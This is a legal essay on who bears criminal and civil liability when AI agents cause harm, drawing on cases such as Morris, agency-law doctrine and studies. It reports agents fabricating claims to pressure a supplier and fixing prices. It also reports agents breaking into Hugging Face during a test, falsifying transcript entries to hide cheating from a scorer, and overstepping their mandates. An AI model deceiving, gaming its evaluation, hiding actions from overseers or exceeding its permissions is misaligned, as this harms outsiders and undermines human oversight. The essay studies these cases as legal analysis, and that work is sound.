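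By Andon Labs' account, GPT-6 Astra never lied while running its vending machine, so honesty in one business evidently doesn't carry over to another with a different target.

Outcomes alone would also have misled an investigator. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster, GPT-6 Astra proposed an inflated swap on the first day, but none took place. An incident database would have had nothing to record, even though GPT-6 Astra had the same aim as in the runs where its partner accepted. Criminal law covers such cases with the offence of attempt, which depends on intent because the harm is missing.

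*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) varied the pressure on agents running small businesses, many of which went bankrupt. It found that the need to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, including harmful ones such as dark-web dealing. In a further experiment, agents using a web browser readily completed transactions when the page hid their illicit context. Those agents may have intended the purchase in every functional sense without knowing the fact that made it a crime.

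### What written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which is a kind of evidence that prosecutors of humans have never had. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) includes both an agent's private reasoning and its email to a competitor in a simulated vending market. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, proposed common prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water because low prices were reducing everyone's profits. In its reasoning, it planned to place another order with a supplier and contact the competitor about pricing before checking its balance. Its purpose is plain, but it shows no sign of guilt and treats price-fixing as a routine task. The absence of guilt wouldn't help a human who had written the same note, because most offences don't require the offender to know that the act is illegal.

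The researchers also checked factual claims in the agents' emails against the simulator's records. Because cash balances change throughout the day, comparing each claimed balance with a single logged figure misclassified too many honest statements as lies. Real logs will have the same problem, since a purchasing agent that quotes last week's price may be lying or may just have outdated information.

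In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' written reasoning is the main evidence that they knew they had left their task and of why they left it. Their actions fit OpenAI's account, that they were looking for solutions to copy, about as well as they fit METR's, that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The incident also happened to include something like the counterfactual test. The agents attacked even though they could already produce the flag, so getting the flag can't have been their whole reason.

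The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, which gave them a motive to tamper with the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were falsified in places, always on a small scale. The agents falsified entries about their actions, which one might expect to be more reliable than their reasoning, and the reasoning helped expose this. Juries often treat a cover-up as a sign that a defendant knew the act was wrong. That inference is weaker here because the agents were hiding their cheating from a scorer that would have failed them for it. The falsification shows that they expected a reader and knew what it would object to, but not that they saw anything wrong with cheating beyond failing the test.

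Investigators of a similar attack may have less to read if future models solve hard problems without writing out their steps. They might have every message the agents sent but no account of why the agents sent them.

### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose an investigator has the second agent's files. Its reasoning reads "quality concerns are the strongest leverage", and its message reports a test that never happened. The investigator then runs a copy of the agent a hundred times in a scenario where the jam maker has already agreed, and in forty of those runs it still sends the claim about glass. The reasoning suggests a plan, but the reruns suggest that the false claim is partly a habit, since the agent makes it even when it has nothing to gain.

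Written reasoning, behaviour and reruns can support different conclusions without any of them being mistaken, because each measures something different. The model writes its reasoning before it acts, and that reasoning may leave out what drove the act or be written to suit an expected reader. The behaviour is what the victim suffered, but a single act is consistent with many aims. Reruns show how the model tends to act under altered conditions. If the false claim appears in 40 of 100 runs when it is useless and in 95 of 100 when it is useful, the discount explains a good deal of the model's lying in general. The reruns can't establish whether the model lied to the jam maker to get the discount or would have lied anyway.

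The reruns may also differ from the original in unintended ways, as the explosives example showed, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it did in the field. An investigator can partly guard against this by removing the need for the discount in a different way in each rerun. For example, the jam maker could have already signed in the first, the manager could have dropped the target in the second, and another supplier could have made up the whole saving in the third. If the agent doesn't make the claim about glass in any of the three, the claim's purpose was very probably to get the discount.

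The legal question determines how much it matters whether an agent makes up safety findings habitually or only under pressure. For a fraud claim, the reasoning and the clean inspection record in the agent's files may be enough, because an agent that fabricates out of habit still states a falsehood even though its files contain the truth. A finding of purpose requires more evidence. The vendor is arguably in a worse position if the fabrication is habitual, because ordinary testing would have revealed it.

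### Whose minds people find guilty

Jurors and people who classify incidents will rarely have a hundred reruns to examine, so they will judge what the agent knew and wanted from an account of what happened. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested how people make these judgments with 513 participants in the United States. Each read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either many people fell ill in a dry season, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

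Participants ascribed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company. They seemed to mean this literally, since they were no more inclined to accept weaker wording, such as that Jarvis merely "had information" about the pollution, for the robot than for the human. They gave all three low ratings for wanting to pollute. Blame depended mostly on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and much less on whether Jarvis was a robot, a person or a company.

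The one exception, which surprised the researchers, came when people fell ill. Participants then blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and they blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when it did harm than when the rain saved everybody. In the version where the robot knew and people fell ill, participants also rated it as knowing less than the human, although the story stated explicitly that Jarvis knew. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after a real harm people look for a human who is "really" responsible, and so blame the machine less.

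The effects were small, the study used a single story, and its participants had never dealt with anything like today's AI agents. The story also told them what Jarvis knew, which would have to be proved in a real case. Still, if people's judgements of what a machine knew can shift even when the story states the answer, they will probably shift more when the only evidence is a long and partly falsified log. People could then decide from the same log that an agent "knew" if the result was a near miss, but "didn't really know" if it was a disaster.

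## When is a person guilty of what an AI agent did?

Jurors may conclude that an AI agent knew what it was doing, but no court can convict the agent. Only a person or a company can be guilty, and a person is usually guilty only if their own state of mind fits the offence. Criminal law has several ways to hold someone responsible for an act that another carried out. They are easy to apply when that person wanted the harm, and harder to apply the less the person wanted or knew.

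### Crimes through a blameless intermediary

A man hands a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is the patient's medicine. She gives the injection and the patient dies. The law treats the man as the killer, as if he had given the injection himself. Criminal lawyers call the nurse an "innocent agent" and the rule "innocent agency".

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 has the same structure, since the operators chose the targets and told Claude that the work was defensive. The Model Penal Code's version of the rule presents a technical obstacle because it covers causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act, and an AI agent isn't a person. US federal law avoids this problem by punishing anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if they had done it themselves. A court could also treat Claude as the operators' tool.

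The rule stops applying once a human intermediary understands the crime. A nurse who knowingly gives the poison is a murderer, and the man becomes her accomplice. An AI agent can't be guilty, so an operator who openly orders a break-in is no less guilty than one who lies to the agent.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers chains in which the AI agent hires people, as agents can already do on a platform called RentAHuman. If an operator wants stolen goods moved and the agent hires a courier who thinks the parcel is ordinary, the operator is guilty through two blameless intermediaries. But if the operator asked for something lawful and the agent came up with the theft, the operator and the courier are both innocent, so no one is guilty under the rule.

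The people who supplied the AI system are harder to convict than the operator, because helping with a crime is usually a crime only if the helper wanted it to succeed. Just Security contrasts two American prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a site full of prostitution ads, edited the ads to hide what was being sold and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty, and three more were convicted at trial. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Nothing in Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign resembles what Backpage did.

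### Choosing not to know

Some people behind an AI agent deliberately avoid finding out about a crime they didn't order. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated such wilful blindness as knowledge. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that defendants are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The case was a civil patent dispute, but the Court took the idea from criminal law.

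The second condition is stricter than the Model Penal Code's rule, under which awareness of a high probability is normally enough. Suppose the retail manager saw the purchasing agent invent a quote in October, believes it probably still does this, and asks the IT department to stop copying her in on its messages. She meets both conditions, but would meet only the first if she had kept receiving the messages and never got round to reading them.

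The doctrine applies to facts that already exist, so it has limited use against someone who has just started an agent. On Monday morning, the manager can't be avoiding knowledge of a false threat because the agent hasn't made one yet. The doctrine fits better when the agent runs for weeks and its user keeps renewing the task without reading the logs. It fits the published account of OpenAI's test badly, because the staff who received the June alert investigated it and found the message board, though they may have misjudged what they found.

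### Releasing an agent despite a known risk

Recklessness requires less than knowledge, because consciously taking an unjustifiable risk is enough. Just Security gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large, aggressive dogs with her husband in a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had threatened people or got out of control about 30 times, professionals had advised her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them unmuzzled, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court later explained that the charge required awareness of endangering someone's life, but not intent to kill.

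By contrast, a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died when the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto caught fire. Indiana prosecutors had argued that executives knew of the car's design flaw and put savings first. Just Security concludes that a general awareness that AI can do harm is unlikely to be enough to establish guilt, but that repeated and specific warnings might be.

Several warnings preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The blogger seldo notes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that the ExploitGym paper of May 2026, co-written by OpenAI researchers, described agents straying from the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different flaw. The model often ignored one rule of the test, which is quite different from attacking an outsider. The complaint California filed against OpenAI in November contains more direct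 warnings. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and that the complaint lists earlier cases that affected outsiders, such as the Wikimedia Foundation.

For a criminal charge, the dates matter more than the total. A case against whoever approved the July 7 restart would need proof that this person had heard of such incidents by then. According to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026), Senator Josh Hawley has called it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* disagrees, because companies routinely remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI had tried to contain this one. That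 article was published in July, before OpenAI's technical report described the June alert. The alert strengthens Hawley's position, but only against people who knew about it. Whoever was on call on June 27 could also be blamed simply for being the nearest human, much as *Operational Agency* (2026) describes happening to the safety driver in the Uber crash.

Recklessness is a crime only when an offence accepts it as the required state of mind. The Model Penal Code's offence of reckless endangerment applies only when somebody is in danger of death or serious injury, so it doesn't cover stealing code or frightening a jam maker. An agent that controls a car or a hospital pump could create such a danger.

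### What Robert Morris intended

Prosecutors have dealt with an escaped program before, in *United States v. Morris*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1991. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a "worm", a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how poor network security was. On November 2, 1988, he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell.

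Morris intended the worm to enter many computers he had no permission to use, but he did not intend it to disable them. He designed it to take up little computing time and limited how often it would copy itself onto a machine that already had it, but he badly underestimated how often it would check the same machine for a copy. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

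The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US statute against hacking, then punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage too. The court disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version applied "knowingly" to both the access and the damage. In 1986, Congress replaced it with the stricter "intentionally", but only before the access. Congress wanted to protect people who access someone else's files by mistake, which Morris had not done. The court upheld his conviction and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

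The comparison with the Hugging Face agents has become popular. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats both as accidents that exposed weaknesses before an enemy could exploit them. It quotes a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency who called the break-in the "most consequential hack" since the worm. The parallel is reasonable as history, because both programs spread further than their makers expected and the makers lost control of them.

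*Morris* helps OpenAI's staff more than it hurts them. Morris was guilty because he meant the worm to enter other people's computers and was mistaken only about what would happen once it was there, whereas OpenAI's staff were mistaken about the entry itself. The case is a much better guide to somebody who sends an agent to break into one company and finds that it has crashed the systems of ten, because being surprised by the damage is no defense.

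### The US statute, provision by provision

Hugging Face hadn't authorised anybody to enter its servers, and a human who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes. But the statute requires a single defendant who meets every element of the offence. The agents sought access on purpose but aren't persons, and the people who launched them, on the published facts, didn't seek access to Hugging Face.

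The table shows how the most relevant offences apply to them and to operators who order a break-in, like those in the espionage campaign. Govinfo, the US government's publishing site, gives the wording of the fraud and damage offences. CustomsMobile, an unofficial site, showed the same wording as of its update check on November 11, 2026.

| Provision | What it requires | Operators who order a break-in | Staff who launched OpenAI's test |
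|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional unauthorised access that obtains information | Guilty if the agent obtains any | No intent to access Hugging Face |
| (a)(4) | Knowing unauthorised access, with intent to defraud, that furthers the fraud and obtains something of value | Guilty if the break-in serves a fraud | No knowledge of the access and no plan to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program or command, and intentionally causing damage | Guilty if they mean to do damage | Started the agents knowingly, but meant no damage |
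| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional unauthorised access that recklessly causes damage | Guilty if they disregard a risk of damage and it happens | No intent to access Hugging Face |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Guilty if damage and loss follow, even by surprise | No intent to access Hugging Face |

Carelessness alone can't make an AI company guilty under provision (a)(5)(B). Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction 15.28, written for federal trials in California and other western states, the government must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and then that the access recklessly impaired data or a system. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that running a capable model with its safeguards off and a restricted link to the outside world could amount to recklessness under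 the provision. But that recklessness concerns the damage, so however carelessly OpenAI ran the test, its carelessness can't establish intentional unauthorised access.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support, *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), and both have the same weakness. In *Bowen*, Porsche sent a software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car. Porsche hadn't meant to damage the car, but it had meant to reach the car's computer. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that victims could sue under the CFAA on a theory of recklessness. But the statute allows such suits only for loss caused "by reason of a violation", so the victim has to establish the same elements, though by a lower standard of proof.

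A prosecutor might reply that the agents' access was legally OpenAI's. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered a related issue in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for customers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a customer gives the agent a task on Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. OpenAI was in the customer's position as well as the developer's, because its staff gave the agents their task. But nobody at OpenAI had asked for anything on Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's customers had asked the agent to go to Amazon.

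The ruling is also narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction and sent the case back to the lower court. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court didn't rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one who accessed a computer. Even then, intent would still be a separate element. The legal scholar Orin Kerr notes that most such statutes require the defendant to know both that they are accessing a computer and that they lack authorisation.

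The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in late July fit the statute even less well. Anthropic says that a configuration error had left some tests connected to the internet, and that the models had been told they had no internet access. It is unclear whether even the models intended to enter a real company's systems, since they may have thought those systems were part of the exercise.

The conclusion in the OpenAI case could have been different if a researcher had noticed the attack on July 11 and told the agents to carry on because the results were interesting. From then on, that researcher would have wanted the unauthorised access and helped to bring it about, so (a)(2) would apply. Watching in silence would be harder to prosecute because it would be an omission.

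President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, changes none of these elements, because a president can't remove an element that Congress put in the statute. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the order tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI for illegal access, including by "employing AI agents" to obtain data for a later crime. The espionage operators fit that description well.

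### The British statute

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result. Its basic offence, in section 1, requires a person to cause a computer to do something with intent to secure access, knowing the access is unauthorised. The intent needn't be directed at any particular computer, so someone who told an agent to break into whatever it could find would be guilty. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI doesn't appear to have had this intent.

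Under section 3, which covers impairing computers, recklessness about the impairment is enough. But the defendant must also know that the act which causes it is unauthorised, so a person who has no idea that an agent has left its test environment does not commit this offence either. Both countries wrote their statutes for intruders who carelessly cause damage, and neither statute has a clear offence for a person who lets out an agent that does the same. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently.

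### The user who hopes for a shortcut

The retail manager has so far been careless at worst. Suppose instead that she has heard that purchasing agents bluff, and types her usual instruction, word for word, hoping her agent will frighten the jam maker in a way she would never dare to put in writing.

The manager's hope could make her guilty, at least in principle. Under the Model Penal Code, a person acts purposely if the result is their conscious object, however unlikely it is. For example, a poor shot who fires at a distant enemy, hoping to hit, has a purpose to kill. If the manager sent her instruction to get a false threat, she used a blameless intermediary to make one. If she only wanted lower prices, she was at most reckless, even if a lie would have privately pleased her, and fraud offences usually require more than recklessness.

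With a human buyer, she would have had to hint at what she wanted, and the buyer could later testify about the hint. An AI agent may lie without any hint. Prosecutors would have a complete record of what she told it, and the record would look innocent. They would have to rely on choices that make little sense unless she wanted the shortcut:

- The vendor's template contained the line "make no false claims", and she deleted it. The line would have cost an honest negotiator nothing.
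- She tried two agents, and dropped the one that bargained honestly because it saved less.
- She read an earlier lie, praised the saving and gave the same instruction again. Her approval doesn't make her guilty of the first lie, but it helps to show what she expected the second time.
- She had worked out from the jam maker's accounts that no honest offer would get 15%.

The deleted line is probably the best evidence of purpose, unless she has another explanation for it. The last item is weaker evidence than it looks, because managers often set impossible targets.

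Without such evidence, no one can tell her apart from an honest manager. An article on the legal site Mondaq illustrates the problem with a struggling hospital whose AI agent handles its billing. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts entering false codes that inflate what the government pays. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for a person who acts "knowingly and willfully", and here no human did. A director who had quietly hoped for this would go free along with one who had not. According to the article, prosecutors will probably turn to civil law, where carelessness is often enough and some statutes double or triple the damages.

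California's case against OpenAI follows that route. The state accuses the company of "knowingly" developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and of being a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It is asking for court-ordered changes, the profits from the alleged practices and $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law. The state doesn't have to show that anybody wanted Hugging Face hacked. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Delaware's Department of Justice has also served the company with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

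Civil law can compensate the victim and take away the profit, but it can't imprison the hopeful director, and a hospital may treat the occasional settlement as a cost of business. The gap in criminal liability also gives users a reason to keep their instructions vague, because spelling out limits creates a record of the risks they had in mind, while typing "get it done" leaves almost none.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* would close part of the gap by making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and by creating an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. The new offence targets deliberate conduct, but strict liability would convict the honest manager along with the hopeful one, and what is common knowledge about AI agents changes every few months. An offence of recklessly releasing an agent seems fairer, because it would still depend on what the person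 was aware of. But it would make careful companies nervous about keeping records. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, since a written risk analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness, but the same document would also prove that whoever signed it knew about the risk.

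## When does agency law make someone answer for an AI agent?

The jam maker can sue the retailer for its losses without proving that anyone committed a crime. It can turn to agency law, the civil rules on when one person's acts, promises and knowledge count as another's. These rules can make a company pay for a lie told by a legal agent, even if its managers never ordered the lie and would have forbidden it. An AI agent isn't a legal agent, so a court has to decide whether the rules still make the retailer liable in some other way.

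In the United States, agency law comes mostly from court decisions. The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarizes those decisions, and courts and legislatures widely rely on it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains its main rules.

### Who can be a legal agent

An agency relationship requires both sides to agree to it and the principal to have control. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates the need for control with *Batzel v. Smith* (2003). A company had given $8,000 to the operator of a website, who then published an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings. The court did not hold the company responsible. The company may have hoped to benefit from the site, but it had no right to decide what the operator published.

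The manager is the retailer's legal agent, since she agreed to work for the company and it can tell her how to do her job. The purchasing agent can't be one, because principals and legal agents must both be persons, which means human beings, companies, governments and other bodies that can hold rights and owe duties. Ability has little to do with it. A child of fairly modest ability can bind an adult principal to a contract that the child couldn't make alone, but a program can't be a legal agent even if it negotiates better than most adults. Such a program is an instrument of whoever uses it, and DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares it to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

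The vendor is a company, so it could be a legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a customer could count as the principal and the firm that provides the AI agent as its legal agent. Much would depend on the contract. A vendor that agreed to negotiate on the retailer's instructions fits the definition reasonably well, but one that only licensed software for the retailer to run looks more like the seller of the fax machine.

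### Actual and apparent authority

A legal agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. The manager had actual authority to seek a 15% discount, but she couldn't reasonably have believed that the retailer wanted her to lie about glass in the jars. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes comments in the Restatement that require a legal agent to interpret instructions and infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants. A human buyer who received the note about "all available leverage" should have understood it to mean larger orders or faster payment. The test for actual authority is harder to apply to the second AI agent, because it depends on what the agent believes, and researchers still disagree about what an AI agent believes or knows.

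Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone may act for a principal, provided that belief comes from something the principal did. DeMott describes a man who used an email address a company had given him to order old railcars, then paid with a cheque that bounced. The seller sued the company and lost. The court reasoned that an email address shows some connection with a company, but that if it were enough to show authority, even the night watchman could sign contracts for the president. In an older case, a representative of Thomas Edison's recording company hired singers on the usual terms, although the company had privately told him to offer only worse ones. The company had to honour the usual terms because it had given him a position in which singers would expect them.

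The jam maker resembles the singers, because the retailer chose to negotiate prices through the AI agent. If the agent had promised to double next year's orders, the retailer would probably have to keep the promise, whatever limits it had set in private. But a rule that enforces deals is little use to the jam maker, which wants to get out of one. Ratification, by which a principal adopts an act afterwards, may help it more. If the retailer's directors learn how the agent got the 15% discount and keep buying jam at that price, a court could find that they have adopted the threat as well as the discount.

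An AI agent may bind a person differently than a human representative would. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a real dispute that began when Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If a human assistant had made that promise, Heyneman could have argued that the organisers relied only on the assistant's word, which can't create apparent authority. If the AI agent is an instrument like a fax machine, its messages were arguably his own words, and he couldn't make that argument.

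The American statutes that let software make contracts also treat it as an instrument. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but neither this act nor a similar federal statute counts it as a person. According to DeMott, the official commentary on the uniform act describes the program as a machine and the tool of the person who uses it. These statutes don't settle who is liable for a false statement the software makes while negotiating a contract.

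### When one agent appoints another

A legal agent may pass work to a subagent only with authority to do so, and it answers to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt explains that this authority normally comes from some sign that the principal agrees, or from an emergency when the legal agent can't reach the principal. Suppose the retailer had hired a firm of negotiators, and the firm had passed the negotiation with the jam maker to a freelancer without asking. The retailer could complain that it had never agreed to the freelancer, and the firm would answer to the retailer for the freelancer's lie.

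The second AI agent is not a subagent, because it is software that other software started. The retailer used both programs, so it can't defend itself by saying that one appointed the other. Likewise, OpenAI ran all the AI agents in the Hugging Face case, so their improvised chain of command does not legally separate the company from the break-in. Subagency will matter more once the AI agents of several companies pass work to one another, because companies can be legal agents.

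Kolt also asks whether an AI agent created by another AI agent should report only to its creator or also to the human at the start of the chain. In the retailer case, a report sent before the message went out would have reached a manager who knew of no complaint about glass.

### What a principal counts as knowing

A legal agent's knowledge normally counts as the principal's own in dealings with outsiders if it matters to the agent's duties. Lawyers call this imputation, and it also covers facts that the legal agent had reason to know. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the basic principle "axiomatic" in an opinion that the American Law Institute quotes.

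If a colleague had warned the manager in October about the invented quote, the law would treat the retailer as having been warned, even if the manager told nobody. The same rule could hurt OpenAI in a civil case. The staff who investigated the June 27 alert learned about the message board. What they learned was clearly material to their job, so it would probably count as the company's knowledge even if it never reached the leaders of the response. OpenAI could still dispute how much it should have inferred from what they learned.

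An AI agent's own knowledge can't be imputed to the retailer, because software isn't a legal agent. This holds even if the second agent's files contain the clean inspection record. But the retailer's quality inspectors are legal agents, and they knew that the jars were clean. Their knowledge is imputed to the retailer, so the retailer knew that the claim was false but didn't know that anyone had made it.

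According to *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013), an exception for disloyalty means that a principal is not charged with knowledge a legal agent gained while acting entirely against the principal. The second AI agent was trying to save the retailer money, so the exception wouldn't help the retailer even if the agent were human. The Hugging Face agents are a harder case. Human employees who broke into another company to fool their own employer's scorer would be acting against the employer, but perhaps not entirely, since they would also be trying to finish the work it had given them.

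### The employee on a frolic

Under respondeat superior, an employer answers for its employees' wrongs only when they are committed within the scope of employment. US criminal law uses a version of this rule against companies. For this purpose, an employee is a legal agent whose principal has the right to control how the work gets done. The scope of employment covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It doesn't cover a "frolic", which is an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

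If a junior buyer had written the message about glass, the retailer would have to pay even if its handbook banned lying, because he was doing assigned work and meant to save the company money. If he had threatened the jam maker over a private grudge, he would have been on a frolic, and the retailer could probably refuse to pay.

DeMott rejects this comparison for software. In her account, a malfunctioning program is not like an employee on a frolic, so a company can't escape responsibility by saying that its program went off on its own. But the same reasoning also removes one basis for the victim's claim, because if the AI agent isn't an employee, there is no employee's wrong for the retailer to answer for. A company whose fax machine garbles a message usually owes damages only if someone there was careless. The jam maker would then have to show that a person was at fault, and even that may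 not be enough when the loss is purely financial.

So the retailer may owe less for its AI agent's lie than for the same lie from a junior buyer. That result is hard to defend, because a company could reduce its liability by replacing its buyers with software. Courts could avoid it by treating the message as the retailer's own statement and combining it with what the quality inspectors knew. An article in Communications of the ACM goes further and proposes recognising sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents. It argues that this status would do more to protect the people who use and deal with programs than to give the programs rights. The status would help the jam maker if courts could also decide when a program has committed fraud.

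### Does the comparison with a legal agent hold?

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation mainly to diagnose problems. Somebody who delegates a task usually knows less about the work than whoever does it, can't write instructions for every situation, and can't be sure of loyalty. For example, an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website has to choose the site, customers and methods itself. The usual remedies, such as profit shares and penalties, don't carry over well to AI agents because they work on people by relying on their concern for money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program built to care about its own resources would have exactly the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

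This diagnosis fits the principal's complaints better than an outsider's. The agent that wrote to the jam maker harmed someone else by pursuing the retailer's target too eagerly, not by being disloyal to the retailer. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose that engineers use agency law as a list of harms to design against, and that developers also train models to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. For the jam maker, however, the useful limit is the Restatement's rule on lawful instructions. A human legal agent has no duty to obey an unlawful order, and loyalty does not excuse fraud.

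Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, objects that the comparison leaves out the developer. An AI agent supposedly acts for its user, but the company that built it has a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" on what it does. Lee calls such companies shadow principals and argues that agency law needs to adapt its existing tools to deal with them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term for platforms and advertisers as well as developers.

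In the retailer case, the vendor and the laboratory both influenced the threat. The vendor's standing text included an instruction to negotiate firmly, and the laboratory's training shaped how the model interpreted it. It is less clear that the agent acted on behalf of either, as it must for them to be principals. The vendor gains nothing directly from cheap jam. A much better example of a developer as principal would be an AI shopping agent that steers customers towards its developer's commercial partners, since the developer would have its own commercial interest in the transaction. The Restatement has rules for a legal agent with more than one principal, including that the agent must tell each principal about the others. Those rules depend on somebody being able to identify the principals, which is the difficulty Lee describes.

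Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, go further and argue that the relationship breaks down altogether. Agency law is built around pairs of one principal and one legal agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does. They also argue that AI agents can't fulfil the four main duties that a legal agent owes:

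- **Loyalty.** In a study of 23 models by Wu and colleagues, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when their instructions favoured the sponsor.
- **Disclosure.** An agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, but they were still in the text of the session.
- **Care.** An agent reset a whole mail server in order to delete one email, and no profession has set a standard for what a careful AI agent would have done.
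- **Obedience.** An agent handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data to somebody who wasn't its owner and had called the request urgent.

Although these failures are good reasons not to trust an AI agent with one's affairs, they are weaker reasons to deny that its principal should answer for it, because an agent's duties follow from the agency relationship and are not conditions for having one. A human broker who cheats his client is still the client's legal agent, and the client may still have to answer to outsiders. The objection about the number of parties is more serious. The law handles long chains of human agents by treating each link as a pair, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge, but it lacks a rule for several parties who steer the same link at once. Cheong and colleagues want liability to rest with whoever can best manage the risk, and they suggest legal presumptions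 against companies that control the evidence.

### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao sorts each harmful step by how the person and the AI were working together, leaving aside whether an AI agent resembles a legal agent in general. Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction, one of which, collaborative planning, has two forms.

| Interaction | Example | Legal rule | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
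| Tool use: a person controls each step | A search query | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning: the person sets the goal, the AI chooses the means | The Davos sponsorship | The test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| Collaborative planning: the AI advises, the person acts | Lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* who filed court cases that ChatGPT had made up | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The person if the AI's uncertainty was plain, the developer if the product hid it |
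| Autonomous drift: the AI replaces the goal | A companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm | Frolic, then strict product liability | The developer |

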